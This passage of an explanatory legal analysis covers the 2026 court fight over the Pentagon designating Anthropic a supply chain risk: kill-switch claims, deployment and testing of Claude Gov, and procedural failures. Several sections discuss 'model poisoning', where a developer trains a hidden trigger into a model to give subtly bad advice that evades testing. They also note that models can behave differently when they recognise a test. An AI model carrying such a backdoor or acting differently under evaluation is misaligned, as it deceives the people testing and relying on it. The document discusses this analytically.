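The leaked memo has a similar problem. On February 27, Amodei sent his staff a 1,600-word message about the dispute. The technology news site The Information revealed it on March 4. In the message, he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Department of lying about them. He wrote that the Department disliked Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he soon apologized for the message, in which he had also called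 OpenAI's staff "gullible".

Harlow cited the message as a sign of hostility toward the Department's leaders and argued that a court may treat speech as evidence of intent. But Hegseth had signed the determination the day before the story appeared and did not mention the message in it. Lin saw nothing in the record to suggest that officials knew about the message. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the leak had infuriated the administration and spurred it to carry out its threat. That account fits the dates only if the leak hastened delivery of Hegseth's letter, which reached Anthropic on March 4.

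The message is also poor evidence that the hostility was one-sided. According to The Information, Amodei had stayed calm in public while Michael called him a "liar" with a "God-complex" on X.

### The argument that remained

By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no more dangerous in itself than any other "black box" model. It wrote in a court filing that Anthropic's real-time access to Claude was "not DoW's true concern". It was now worried about "model poisoning", in which a developer deliberately trains hidden faults or limits into a model before delivering it.

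At the hearing, Harlow tied this danger to his point that the Department cannot inspect a model as it can a rifle. He said the Department needs the latest models, so it must keep buying new versions, and each one gives the developer another chance to add a guardrail, possibly without disclosing it. The Department therefore depends on the supplier's honesty at every delivery. Harlow argued that Anthropic had given it reasons for doubt by refusing "all lawful uses", questioning an operation and taking the contract talks public. He added that Michael had worried about whether the company would protect classified details.

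Lin asked whether AI was different from other military products, since a drone maker could also slip in software that made a later shipment self-destruct. Harlow replied that AI differed fundamentally even from traditional software.

On this theory, signing would not have solved the problem. The government wrote that Anthropic could secretly make Claude follow "its moral and policy judgments" whatever rights the contract gave the Department. The argument is consistent, because the Department would have little reason to rely on a promise from a company it distrusted. But it is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, which threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused to sign.

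The evidence that trust had broken down during the negotiations was also thin. The government pointed to one email in which Michael mentioned the "threat environment" and the need for trust, but in it he was asking Anthropic to trust the Department. Mongan added that every leading AI company builds opaque models and has privileged access to them. He said a real saboteur would have agreed to anything and then quietly done the damage, instead of taking a public stand over two contract terms.

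Two of the three appeals judges hearing the parallel case in May were more receptive to the government. Judge Gregory Katsas said there was a "concern that the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". They suggested that this unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic were together reason enough to see a potential risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

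## Could Anthropic change or switch off Claude once the military had it?

According to the evidence in the California case, Anthropic could not alter a Claude model, shut it down or see what anyone asked it once the Department of War had the model running on its own systems. By the summer of 2026 the government had stopped arguing otherwise. But Anthropic does shape each model before delivery, so the government's remaining argument was that the company might hide something in a future version that the Department's tests would miss.

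In the August ruling, Judge Lin based her account of the technology mostly on sworn declarations by two Anthropic executives. The chief science officer explained how large language models work and how they can go wrong. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public sector, described how Claude gets onto military systems and what Anthropic can do once it is there. The Department's documents contained very little on either subject. The Michael memo warned of backdoors and of a shutdown in the middle of an operation, but Lin found nothing in the administrative record that explained, "even at a high level", how Anthropic would manage it.

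### How Claude gets onto a military system

Anthropic supplies the model, and others decide whether and when the military uses it. Ramasamy's account comes down to four steps:

1. Anthropic trains a model and provides it to the Department or to one of its main contractors.
2. The Department and outside cloud providers test the model's security and evaluate its behavior.
3. If they are satisfied, the Department approves the model for operational use and decides when to deploy it.
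4. The model stays as it is until the Department replaces it with a new one, which has to go through the same tests.

In the second step, the testers give Claude prompts that imitate the work it will do and compare its responses with a baseline and with what people produce. If the Department wanted Claude to summarize intelligence reports, for example, testers could give it sample reports and compare its summaries with those of experienced analysts. Anthropic doesn't carry out or supervise the evaluation and only responds to the Department's feedback and requests. According to Anthropic's brief in the parallel case, the government can directly test any aspect of the model's behavior.

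The fourth step addresses Michael's worry about "drift". Training fixes the numbers that determine how Claude responds, and using the deployed model does not change them, so the model cannot gradually get worse on its own. Anthropic also cannot introduce new data into a model that the Department is already running.

A static model can still be unreliable. It may answer the same question differently on two occasions or handle an unfamiliar situation badly. But these faults were in the model when the Department received it, and the Department can look for them before anyone depends on it.

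The word "update" caused some confusion in the case. A company that sells ordinary software can often send customers a patch overnight that changes a few lines of code. Anthropic cannot patch Claude this way and has to train a new model instead. The new model replaces the old one completely, but only after the Department has tested and approved it. James Harlow, the government's lawyer, accepted part of this at the July hearing. According to Parloff, he said updating an AI model was not like patching software, because the Department had to install the new model on its system.

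### What Anthropic could still see and do

After deployment, Anthropic cannot read the Department's prompts, and its staff cannot log in to a Department system to modify or disable a running model. Anthropic said in its brief that there was "no back door or remote kill switch". The company could refuse to supply the next model, but the current one would keep working.

In the Washington case, Michael did not accept this at first. In a new declaration that spring, he listed ways Anthropic could supposedly "continue to affect the functioning of its models" after delivery, and mentioned "cleared Anthropic engineers", meaning employees with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the Department could give these engineers access to a deployed model, and that they would be doing the Department's work under its supervision.

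People from Anthropic might sometimes work on a deployed model, but only if the Department gave them access. An engineer could abuse that access, as could any contractor's employee who works on a sensitive system. The Department could deal with this risk by watching the engineers closely or by keeping them out.

Michael's fear of interference would have made more sense if the military had used the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic protects that version in three ways, and Claude Gov differs from it most in the second.

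| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov for the Department |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably | Anthropic also adapts the model to handle classified material, which the commercial version may refuse |
| Monitoring | Safeguards can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful in real time, and sometimes intervene | A monitor records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
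| Usage policy | Customers accept the standard restrictions | The policy has fewer restrictions, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |

An official who knew only the commercial product could reasonably have believed that Anthropic could monitor a customer and intervene. Lin concluded that the Department's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have cleared up if asked. Michael had been negotiating with the company for three months when he wrote the memo. Anthropic said in its brief that the Department never raised a concern during that time about the company taking technical steps to disrupt the military.

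### Why the two restrictions were only promises

The monitoring built into Claude Gov cannot enforce the usage restrictions. Suppose an analyst used the model to build profiles of thousands of Americans from location records the government had bought. Anthropic would consider this mass surveillance. The monitor might give the analyst's prompts high risk scores, but it could not block them or change Claude's answers. Anthropic wouldn't see the scores or the prompts, so it probably wouldn't find out.

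If Anthropic found out some other way, perhaps from a news story, it could protest, claim a breach of contract or decline to provide another model, but none of these would stop the analyst's work that day. For this reason Lin described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic had no technical way to exercise the "operational veto" that Michael feared. According to its brief, it had also offered to disclaim any such veto in the contract.

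Claude's training, however, stays with the model after delivery. If training had made Claude reluctant to help with some task, Claude might refuse the analyst even though Anthropic was not watching. Anthropic built Claude Gov partly to avoid refusals like those at the CDC, but a company that can do that can also train a model to be less cooperative. The government's later argument depended on this possibility.

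### How far can the declarations be trusted?

Most of the details about deployment come from Ramasamy, who works for Anthropic. But the government was well placed to contradict him, because the Department controls the systems that Claude runs on. If Anthropic had a way into them, the Department's engineers could have described it. They could also have explained what the Department's tests involve and what they tend to miss. The government gave Lin no such evidence.

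The government itself relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing when it asked Lin to rule in its favor, which makes his declaration harder to dismiss as a company's flattering account of its own product.

The government did argue that Anthropic should have sent the declaration to the Department instead of filing it in court. Lin thought this made "little sense", since Anthropic learned the basis for the designation only after it had sued.

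The judge had to decide the Administrative Procedure Act claims on the administrative record, so she used Ramasamy's declaration only as background on a technology that the record did not explain, and said she would have reached the same conclusion without it. The declarations mattered more on the due process claim, where that limit did not apply. They showed what Anthropic could have told the Department if it had had a chance to respond before the designation.

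### What the government conceded

The government conceded two points, though Lin stated the first more strongly than its lawyers had. They said real-time access was not the Department's true concern, without saying whether such access exists. But they also offered no evidence that Anthropic could affect a model during an operation. Lin took this as a concession that the risk was "entirely unfounded".

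That is a fair reading under the rules of summary judgment, because the government had not answered Anthropic's detailed evidence. Lin wrote that the assertions in the Michael memo would not have been enough, because nothing in the record supported them. Still, no official ever told her the memo was mistaken, and Michael had defended a version of the claim in the Washington case that spring.

The kill switch was also no longer central when the appeals judges heard that case on May 19. Judge Gregory Katsas suggested they "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" and consider the model's unpredictability instead, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested the main issue was trust.

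Second, the government conceded that Claude is inherently no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On the Administrative Procedure Act claim, it did not argue that any technical capability unique to Anthropic had led to the designation. In Washington, the company had argued that the risk of drift raised in the memo would apply to all AI models, and that many leading AI companies employ foreign nationals, which the government had listed as another risk.

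This concession weakened the technical case for singling out Anthropic. If the Department replaced Claude with a rival's model, it would still depend on a system it could not fully inspect, from a developer that could have hidden something in it. The switch would make the Department safer only if the rival were more trustworthy.

Both sides agreed that Claude could behave unpredictably. Anthropic's chief science officer told the court that models can act against the goals of the people who trained them, or pick up mistaken judgments from their training data. These risks grow when a model acts with little human supervision, and Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare for much the same reason. Anthropic wanted to limit the military's use of Claude because of this unpredictability, which the government came to treat as a reason to distrust the company.

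### Could Anthropic hide something in the next version?

The "model poisoning" argument fits the facts about deployment much better than the kill switch argument did, because Anthropic controls how its models are trained. The Michael memo had briefly raised the possibility of an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" that would be hard to detect. In May, Swingle told the appeals judges that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", Axios reported. The government feared that Anthropic would build them into Claude without announcing them.

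How worrying this is depends on what Anthropic might hide. The Department's tests would probably catch a broad restriction. Lin noted that the Department tests each model on the scenarios it plans to use it for. If a new Claude refused to help plan air strikes, testers who asked it to plan one would find out immediately, and the Department could reject the model before any unit relied on it.

A fault that appears only in rare circumstances would be much harder to find. Anthropic could, in principle, train a model to give good advice in almost every case and subtly bad advice when a certain phrase or situation came up. Testers cannot try every possible prompt, so such a model could pass every test and then fail during an operation.

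Sabotaging a particular mission this way would be difficult, though. Anthropic could not contact the model after delivery or see its prompts, so it would have to choose the fault's trigger during training. It would then have to hope that the trigger appeared in something Claude read at the right moment, but not during the Department's tests.

Lin found that Anthropic had offered evidence that the testing was good enough to identify vulnerabilities, and that the government had offered none that it wasn't. The administrative record contained no discussion of the Department's ability to test Claude and no explanation of why testing would fail to reveal hidden biases. Lin did not find that the tests would catch every such fault, and elsewhere in the August ruling she accepted that many defense technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into their products "without detection, if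 they wanted to".

Research from 2025 and 2026 partly supports the government's worry. Investigators have found behavior that other researchers deliberately hid in models, but no method reliably finds all of it, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test.

The government could therefore have made a serious argument about the limits of testing. A Department expert might have described what its evaluations cover, which kinds of hidden fault they would miss and whether further tests would help. Judges usually defer to such technical judgments, especially on national security. The Department instead asserted that models are opaque, then gave its reasons for distrusting Anthropic.

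Even if testing is imperfect, the Department decides whether to deploy a new model. If it distrusted the next Claude, it could keep the current one, whose behavior it had already seen in use, or change suppliers. Anthropic's lawyer in Washington similarly told the appeals judges that the government could simply not buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government. When Lin considered due process, she reasoned that because the Department could refuse a future model, the fear that someone might poison it was not an emergency, and the government had time to hear Anthropic's response before acting.

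Harlow implied that keeping an old model has a drawback when he spoke of needing the latest versions. But Parloff reported that at the same hearing Harlow told Lin the Department was winding down its use of Anthropic's products and expected to finish by September 30. After that date, the Department would have no reason to install another Claude model itself, and a poisoned one could reach it only inside a contractor's product.

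Buyers of AI do have to trust their suppliers to some extent, as the government argued, and the D.C. Circuit later held, under the other statute, that the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology. But in Lin's court the government had accepted that Claude posed no special technical danger. Other developers could also poison a model, so the government's case depended on showing that Anthropic, unlike them, might actually do so.

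## Why did Anthropic not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk?

Judge Lin held that section 3252 covers an adversary who might secretly sabotage a military system, and that the Department had no reason to expect this of Anthropic. The company had openly refused a contract term and offered to help the Department replace it. Her reasoning in the August ruling can be set out in four steps:

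1. A supply chain risk is the danger that an adversary will sabotage a covered system or subvert it in a similar way.
2. Openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage or anything like it.
3. Anthropic's position could therefore matter only as a sign that the company might commit sabotage later.
4. Nothing in the administrative record gives a reason to expect that.

The government made two arguments against this conclusion. Emil Michael wrote in his memo that the contract terms themselves were a supply chain risk. The Justice Department's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's behavior showed it might sabotage a future model. Lin relied mainly on the text of the statute to answer Michael's argument, and mainly on the record to answer the lawyers'.

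### Is a contract restriction a form of sabotage?

Michael argued that the "operational veto" Anthropic sought through its contract "triggers the legal definition". Lin replied that Congress had aimed the law at "covert acts or hacks", not at a company's openly stated position on its contract. She found the same concern in the Senate report behind the law, which warned of malicious code.

Hidden code is dangerous because the buyer doesn't know about it, but the Department could read, negotiate or reject the usage policy that banned mass surveillance.

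But the word "covert" does not appear in the definition, and people sometimes commit sabotage openly. The definition also covers anyone who might "otherwise subvert" a system so as to "deny" its use. Michael could have used those words to make a better argument: a supplier that forbids lawful uses denies the Department part of the system's use, and so subverts its operation.

Lin did not analyze the phrase "otherwise subvert" in detail, but her reading fits it better. The phrase follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the specific terms before it. Claude with usage restrictions also did what the contract said it would. If a limit on use counted as subversion, an ordinary software license that capped the number of users might count too.

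The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, disagreed with Lin. In a statement the next day, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), it said she had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the institute, accepted that judges may review national security decisions and that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he said a company could not expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The institute had also argued, in the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or condition access can create a risk even if the supplier does not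 intend sabotage.

Anthropic's contract terms do create uncertainty for the military. Commanders planning an operation that combines intelligence on foreign targets with records about Americans may think it lawful and still not know whether Anthropic would call it mass surveillance. If the company did, it could claim a breach of contract and refuse to supply the next model. A military that relied on Claude would have good reason to avoid that risk.

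But this is a reason to refuse the contract, which Lin agreed the Department could do. Section 3252 covers malicious acts, so a risk that exists "even without an intent to sabotage" falls outside it. The Pentagon itself had said in 2015 that the definition covered only malicious threats. The facts also weaken Thayer's argument, because Anthropic could not alter a model that the Department was already running and could withhold only a future one. Congress could widen the law to cover dependence on a restrictive supplier, but the statute Hegseth used does not mention such dependence.

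### Can an American company be an adversary?

Some of Anthropic's supporters wanted Lin to rule that an adversary must have a connection to a foreign threat. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, made this argument in a brief to her court. It said that "adversary" means a hostile opponent and, in national security law, more specifically someone aligned with or serving a foreign threat. It argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" supported this reading.

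The dictionary definitions the group cited don't go that far. Black's Law Dictionary defines an adversary as an opponent, especially opposing counsel, and Merriam-Webster includes anyone who "contends with, opposes, or resists". Anthropic would meet either definition, as would any company that sues the Department or bargains hard with it. Black's entry on sabotage includes the "knowingly defective production" of materials for national defense, which fits a deliberately poisoned AI model quite well, regardless of who makes it.

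The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation had a better argument about the consequences of such a broad reading. If every opponent in a negotiation counted as an adversary, section 3252 would place almost no limit on the Secretary. The Constitution requires Congress to give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow when it hands them power, and the group argued that this reading would leave the law without one. Courts try to avoid readings that would make a law unconstitutional.

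Lin did not adopt the requirement of a foreign connection. She wrote that "most hostile adversaries are foreign actors", which allows that some may not be. In her March opinion, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026), she had rejected the "Orwellian notion that an American company may be branded" a potential adversary on the government's theory. In the corresponding passage of the August ruling, she wrote about any "IT vendor" and did not mention nationality.

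That was the safer approach. An American firm could plant a backdoor for money or out of political conviction, and Congress would hardly have wanted the Pentagon to keep buying from it just because its owners were citizens. The government was therefore right that an adversary need not be a foreign enemy, but it still had to explain why Anthropic might sabotage a military system.

The D.C. Circuit also relied on a dictionary in the Washington case, which concerned a different statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the court for doing so at key points when Congress's own words suggest that Congress had other threats in mind.

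### From public criticism to a poisoned model

The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic's public criticism and an executive's question about an operation had led to a loss of trust, which raised the danger of a poisoned model. In their summary judgment brief, they argued that Anthropic might resort to sabotage if it didn't get its way in the negotiations.

Lin was willing to assume that a supplier's stubbornness might make the Department "doubt its trustworthiness", but she said the government had not explained the "inferential leap" from distrust to sabotage. Anthropic had been open about what it wanted. One employee had asked about one use of Claude and had done nothing further. Sabotage, Lin wrote, "would ordinarily be a surprising culmination" to months of cordial talks.

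The word "cordial" came from a sworn statement on Anthropic's side and described the private negotiations. The public quarrel was much less polite, but the emails in the record support Lin's description. In January, for example, Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the restrictions and wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Department's expertise in running operations.

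James Harlow, who argued for the government in July, accepted that distrust alone was not enough. According to Parloff, he told Lin that the Department needed "articulable facts" to show why it had lost trust, and said that Michael's memo supplied them. But Lin was looking for facts that made sabotage more likely, and Harlow's facts only explained why officials had fallen out with Anthropic.

Lin found that the government had identified no articulable basis to believe that Anthropic had tried or planned to interfere with military operations. The Department could have supplied one by finding, for example, tampering in an earlier model, messages in which Anthropic's staff discussed a hidden restriction, or a link between the company and a hostile government.

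The government could have relied more on Anthropic's principles in its argument. The company had said that removing the restrictions "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". People who feel that strongly might look for another way to enforce a limit after losing a contract dispute. Harlow came close to making this argument when he said that a "corporate moral judgment" might end up in a future model.

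This gives Anthropic a possible motive for sabotage, but the rest of its conduct is evidence against it. Anthropic could honestly avoid helping with work it objected to by no longer supplying the Department, and it repeatedly offered to do that. Secret sabotage would make more sense for a company that could not stop supplying the Department. Hegseth's other threat, to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions, would have put it in roughly that situation.

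The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, so its case rested on Anthropic's behavior. Lin thought the company stood out only because it had asked questions and publicly explained why it refused the Department's terms. That account is slightly too simple, since the refusal itself and Michael's worry about classified details also mattered to the government. But neither shows that the company was likely to damage its own product.

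### What would happen if distrust were enough?

Lin also worried about how a future Secretary might use the government's reading. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". She called the opposite view "breathtakingly broad" and said it would make the law's limits on the Secretary meaningless.

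Section 3252 allows the Secretary to exclude a company without a hearing, so the definition of a supply chain risk is an important limit on his power. If his own distrust satisfies the definition, he effectively decides whether that limit applies to him. For example, a company that makes command software for warships might complain to a reporter that the Navy pays its bills late. If the Secretary then said he no longer trusted the company, the government's reasoning might let him designate it a supply chain risk, because the software is too complex to inspect fully and the next version could contain a hidden fault.

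Normally the Navy could exclude such a company from future work only by debarring or suspending it for a recognized cause, such as fraud or a serious breach of contract. Lin warned that a trust test would "eviscerate" contractors' usual protections. Officials would rarely try to prove misconduct if they could exclude a company by saying they no longer trusted it.

Harlow's requirement of articulable facts would impose some limit, since a Secretary could not simply say that he disliked a company. But the facts Harlow thought sufficient included refusing a contract term, asking about a product's use and speaking to the press, and many contractors do at least one of these. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises a similar concern about the Washington decision, arguing that it widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less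 certain of their position. CCIA is a technology trade association whose members sell to the government, so it has an interest in a narrow reading.

### Did the Department need a designation to get rid of Claude?

Even when a real supply chain risk exists, the Secretary may exclude a company only if doing so is "necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk". Lin thought labeling a supplier a risk because officials found it too arrogant or too hard to trust would "gut" this requirement.

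The Department could have protected itself more simply by no longer buying Claude. Nobody disputed that it could use its normal purchasing powers to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems. Amodei had offered more than once to help it move to another supplier, so the Department had no reason to fear that Anthropic would resist the change.

The government replied that this would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. The objection is serious because the military got much of its access to Claude through other companies' platforms. The Department could cancel its own agreement with Anthropic and still receive Claude inside a system it bought from someone else.

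Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo and that the debarment rules already restrict subcontracts. She added that nothing in the record explained why the Department thought such measures were inadequate.

Her example from the debarment rules is not very convincing. The rule she cited applies to companies that the government has already debarred, suspended or proposed for debarment, and to those that have agreed to be excluded. The Department would first have had to start one of those processes against Anthropic, and a disagreement over contract terms would probably not have been sufficient cause.

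According to Wiley Connect, the government's lawyers said in March that the Department could forbid contractors to use Claude even as a tool for writing software, without relying on the section 3252 designation. The Department never explained to Lin why it could not keep Claude out of the systems contractors delivered in the same way.

### How much should a judge defer on a security risk?

The government argued that predicting supply chain risks falls within the Department's special expertise, so Lin's review had to be "most deferential". The statute's wording supports this argument, since it refers to a risk that an adversary "may" act. Officials who waited for proof of sabotage would often act too late. Judges also know less than the Department about military systems and are not responsible when those systems fail. According to Parloff, Harlow told Lin at the hearing that Hegseth bears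 the ultimate responsibility for protecting national security systems.

Lin replied that even "maximum deference" could not save the designation, because the Department had no articulable basis to suspect covert sabotage. Deference matters most when an agency has weighed evidence that could point either way. If the Department had found suspicious behavior in a Claude model and its experts had disagreed about the cause, it would hardly have been Lin's place to choose between them. But the Department had no such evidence, so there was no assessment of it for her to defer to.

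Her standard may seem too strict for security work. Organizations looking for threats from their own employees often start by examining attitudes, such as a grievance or a conflict of loyalties, because a careful saboteur leaves no other sign. An engineer who openly despises his employer's main customer may well deserve closer attention before he works on that customer's systems. The Department could say it treated Anthropic the same way.

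But closer attention usually means investigating. The Department could have questioned Anthropic about the executive's remark, tested its next model more thoroughly or restricted its engineers' access. An attitude might justify any of these steps, but permanent exclusion under a law about sabotage requires more. In his memo, Michael used the company's attitude to justify exclusion without explaining why the company would act on that attitude.

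Deference is still the most uncertain part of Lin's statutory ruling, however. The record showed both opaque technology and a broken relationship, which another judge might have thought were enough to show a risk. The D.C. Circuit later upheld the parallel designation.

### What did the judge mean by "baseless"?

Lin wrote in her introduction that "the broad measures imposed on Anthropic were illegal and baseless". A few lines earlier, she had written that there was no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". An articulable basis is a reason that an official can put into words and support with facts. American courts use similar language about police stops, which an officer must justify with specific facts rather than a hunch.

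The judge called the possibility that Anthropic would secretly poison a model "undisputedly hypothetical", meaning that nobody had shown it was happening or about to happen. She did not find that the risk was zero, declare Claude safe, vouch for the company's character, or say that the Department was wrong to prefer another supplier.

Lin found that the Department had no reason to think Anthropic was more likely than other AI developers to hide a fault in a model it sold to the military. Suppose every developer had the same one in a thousand chance of doing so. That risk would justify careful testing of every supplier's models, and perhaps a rule against using AI for some tasks, but it would not justify calling one developer an adversary.

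Lin's finding also depended on the government's evidence, so new evidence could in principle support a different decision. At the July hearing, Harlow said that if Lin sent the designation back, the Department would probably correct any deficiencies and reach the same result. Michael Mongan, for Anthropic, said the Department had no viable way to designate the company lawfully. Under Lin's reading of section 3252, the Department would need evidence that Anthropic might sabotage Claude, and another memo about the negotiations would not be enough.

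## Which required steps did the Pentagon skip?

Judge Lin found that the Pentagon failed to properly complete three steps required before an exclusion under section 3252. Nothing in the Department's file showed that it had considered milder measures. Hegseth's letters to Congress left out the legally required discussion of those measures. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the Department's own regulation assigns that job to the under secretary for intelligence. The government replied that these mistakes had made no difference. Lin held in the August ruling that they might have, so the designation would have been unlawful even if Anthropic had fit the definition of a supply chain risk.

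### Checks inside the government

A company facing debarment can defend itself, which gives officials a chance to learn that their facts are wrong. Section 3252 removes that chance, and several companies objected when the Pentagon wrote its regulations. One wanted suppliers to be able to "clear their names when falsely accused". Another proposed a dispute procedure in which the companies' lawyers could see the evidence under a protective order or a security clearance. The Pentagon refused in 2015 because exclusions would generally rest on classified intelligence.

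That is a good reason when the Pentagon suspects a router maker of working for a foreign spy service, since revealing the evidence could expose an informant. It did not fit Anthropic's case, in which the government filed the entire administrative record on the court's public docket.

Without the company's objections, officials have to catch their own mistakes. When the Department of Defense first added the power to its regulations in 2013, it described the required steps as limits on when the government could use that power. Most of those steps still apply.

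| Required step | Source of the requirement | What happened in Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Consult procurement or other relevant officials | Statute | Two senior officials reported that they had done so, and Lin did not fault this step |
| Obtain a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence | Regulation | Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it |
| Obtain a joint recommendation from the acquisition under secretary and the chief information officer | Regulation | Both officials recommended the designation and attached Michael's memo |
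| Determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Statute and regulation | Hegseth stated both conclusions, but the record contains no analysis of other measures |
| Notify Congress, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered | Statute and regulation | Hegseth sent six identical letters without that discussion |

The steps guard against different mistakes. Intelligence officials have no stake in the purchase and are well placed to judge whether a supplier is hostile or has only displeased someone. The acquisition and technology chiefs know which systems depend on the supplier and what the Department would lose without it. The written determination requires the Secretary to compare exclusion with milder options before choosing it. The notice to Congress lets people who do not work for him question his reasons,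 and Lin added that it preserves those reasons for the record.

### Did anyone consider milder measures?

Lin called the written determination about less intrusive measures one of the law's "central safeguards". Hegseth wrote in his formal determination, his letters to Congress and his letter to Anthropic that such measures were "not reasonably available", but he never named a milder measure or explained why one would fail. Michael later swore in a declaration for the lawsuit that the Department had considered less restrictive means, but he gave no details either.

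Lin called these statements "boilerplate" and concluded that Hegseth had probably never made the reasoned determination the law requires. She relied on a 2016 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states, which held that an agency breaks the law when it gives "lip service" to a standard without applying it.

She inferred this from the lack of any written analysis, and officials might have discussed alternatives in a meeting without taking notes. The government could also have pointed out that the statute requires a written determination but doesn't expressly require the Secretary to include his full reasoning in it. But he does have to give Congress his reasons, so if the analysis existed, someone should have written it down for the letters to Congress. In its March opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) called its omission from the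 letters "particularly telling" for this reason. The government therefore knew about the gap when it later certified the full administrative record, and still produced no analysis.

The Pentagon had also promised more than this in its 2015 answers to companies. It wrote that its notices to Congress would summarize its "mitigation analysis", and that it would discuss risks and possible remedies with suppliers that had the proper clearances, as long as the talks did not endanger troops, systems or intelligence operations. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, so even a classified concern would not necessarily have ruled out such a discussion.

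### What an adequate record might have contained

The following list is an illustration. Lin did not prescribe any particular set of alternatives. Suppose that before March 3 an official had written two or three pages on the options below:

- **Ending the contract.** The Department could have cancelled its agreement with Anthropic and moved to another supplier. Amodei had offered to help with the move in emails that are in the Department's own file. The official would have had to identify the danger that remained, perhaps that Claude could still arrive inside a contractor's product.
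- **Testing new versions more tightly.** The Department could have kept the Claude model it was already using and put any replacement through longer trials. To reject this option, the official would have had to describe the hidden faults that better tests would still miss.
- **Ordinary debarment.** This would have covered many subcontracts and given Anthropic a chance to respond. The official might have objected that it would take too long, or that a dispute over contract terms was not a recognized cause. The second answer would have invited the question of why the same dispute justified a harsher label.
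- **A narrower exclusion.** Hegseth could have kept Anthropic out of one weapons purchase instead of every covered system permanently. The official would have had to explain why Claude was as dangerous in a system for translating intercepted messages as in one that controls a weapon.

An official who considered these options might still have recommended exclusion. The law does not require the Secretary to choose a milder measure that would not work, and judges would normally defer to a reasoned written finding that testing was inadequate. The government's best argument, about Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, would have carried more weight in such a finding than it did when government lawyers raised it in court.

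### The letters to Congress

The United States Code requires notice to the defense committees of Congress, and also to the House and Senate intelligence committees when the systems belong to an intelligence program. At the March hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that none of Hegseth's six letters contained the required discussion of alternatives.

Members of Congress can hold hearings, demand documents and restrict an agency's money, but Hegseth's letters gave them only his conclusion, with no reasoning to question. If he had written that he had considered ending the contract and rejected the idea, a senator could have asked why, since Anthropic had offered to leave.

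The government pointed out in court that Congress had not asked for more information. Lin answered that this did not show what Congress would have done "if briefed as required".

The notice to Congress may also have come too late. The Secretary may use the power "only after" he has notified Congress, which the Pentagon described in 2013 as advance notice. Hegseth sent the letters when he made the designation, four days after he had announced on X that his decision was final. Lin mentioned their timing but based her finding on what they left out.

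### The author of the risk assessment

When Lin ruled, the Pentagon's purchasing regulation (DFARS, *Determination and notification*) still required an assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the two senior officials relied on Michael's memo. In their recommendation, they attributed the risk analysis to the chief information officer, who was one of the two.

Lin pointed out that Michael was "simultaneously engaged in contract negotiations with Anthropic". A negotiator who has failed for three months to get what he wants is badly placed to judge whether the other side is an enemy. Even if he is right, he will find it hard to separate the danger from his own frustration. Michael counted the company's stubbornness and its statements to the press as evidence against it. An intelligence official who wasn't involved in the negotiations would have been more likely to ask what evidence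 there was of sabotage.

Michael defended his role in a declaration, saying that his office had taken over AI-related supply chain risk assessments after several reorganizations in 2025 because of its "institutional and subject matter expertise". This division of work is sensible, since an office that deals with AI every day should understand it better than most intelligence officials do. But here the expertise did not prevent the basic error about Anthropic's access to deployed models.

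Lin rejected the defense because Michael did not claim that the intelligence under secretary had been unavailable, or that the Department had amended the regulation to let someone else do the job. Reorganizing offices does not by itself change a published regulation.

The government could have made a better argument, that the Department was following the newer law. Congress had removed this step from the statute in December 2024, and parts of the regulation are plainly out of date. For example, the regulation still requires the notice to Congress to describe the Department's market survey, which Congress dropped from the statute in the same amendment.

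That would probably not have saved the designation, because the old regulation still bound the Department. The Department had 14 months to change it and knew a quick way to do so, having put the original rule into force in 2013 without first asking for public comment, citing "urgent and compelling reasons". Still, this was the least serious of the three failures, because Congress had decided that the Secretary could skip this step, while the missing analysis and the incomplete letters violated the statute.

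### Could the mistakes have made no difference?

The government's main defense was harmless error, the rule that a court should not overturn a decision because of a mistake that could not have mattered. For instance, a court would not cancel the designation just because Hegseth had misdated a letter to Congress, if he had done so.

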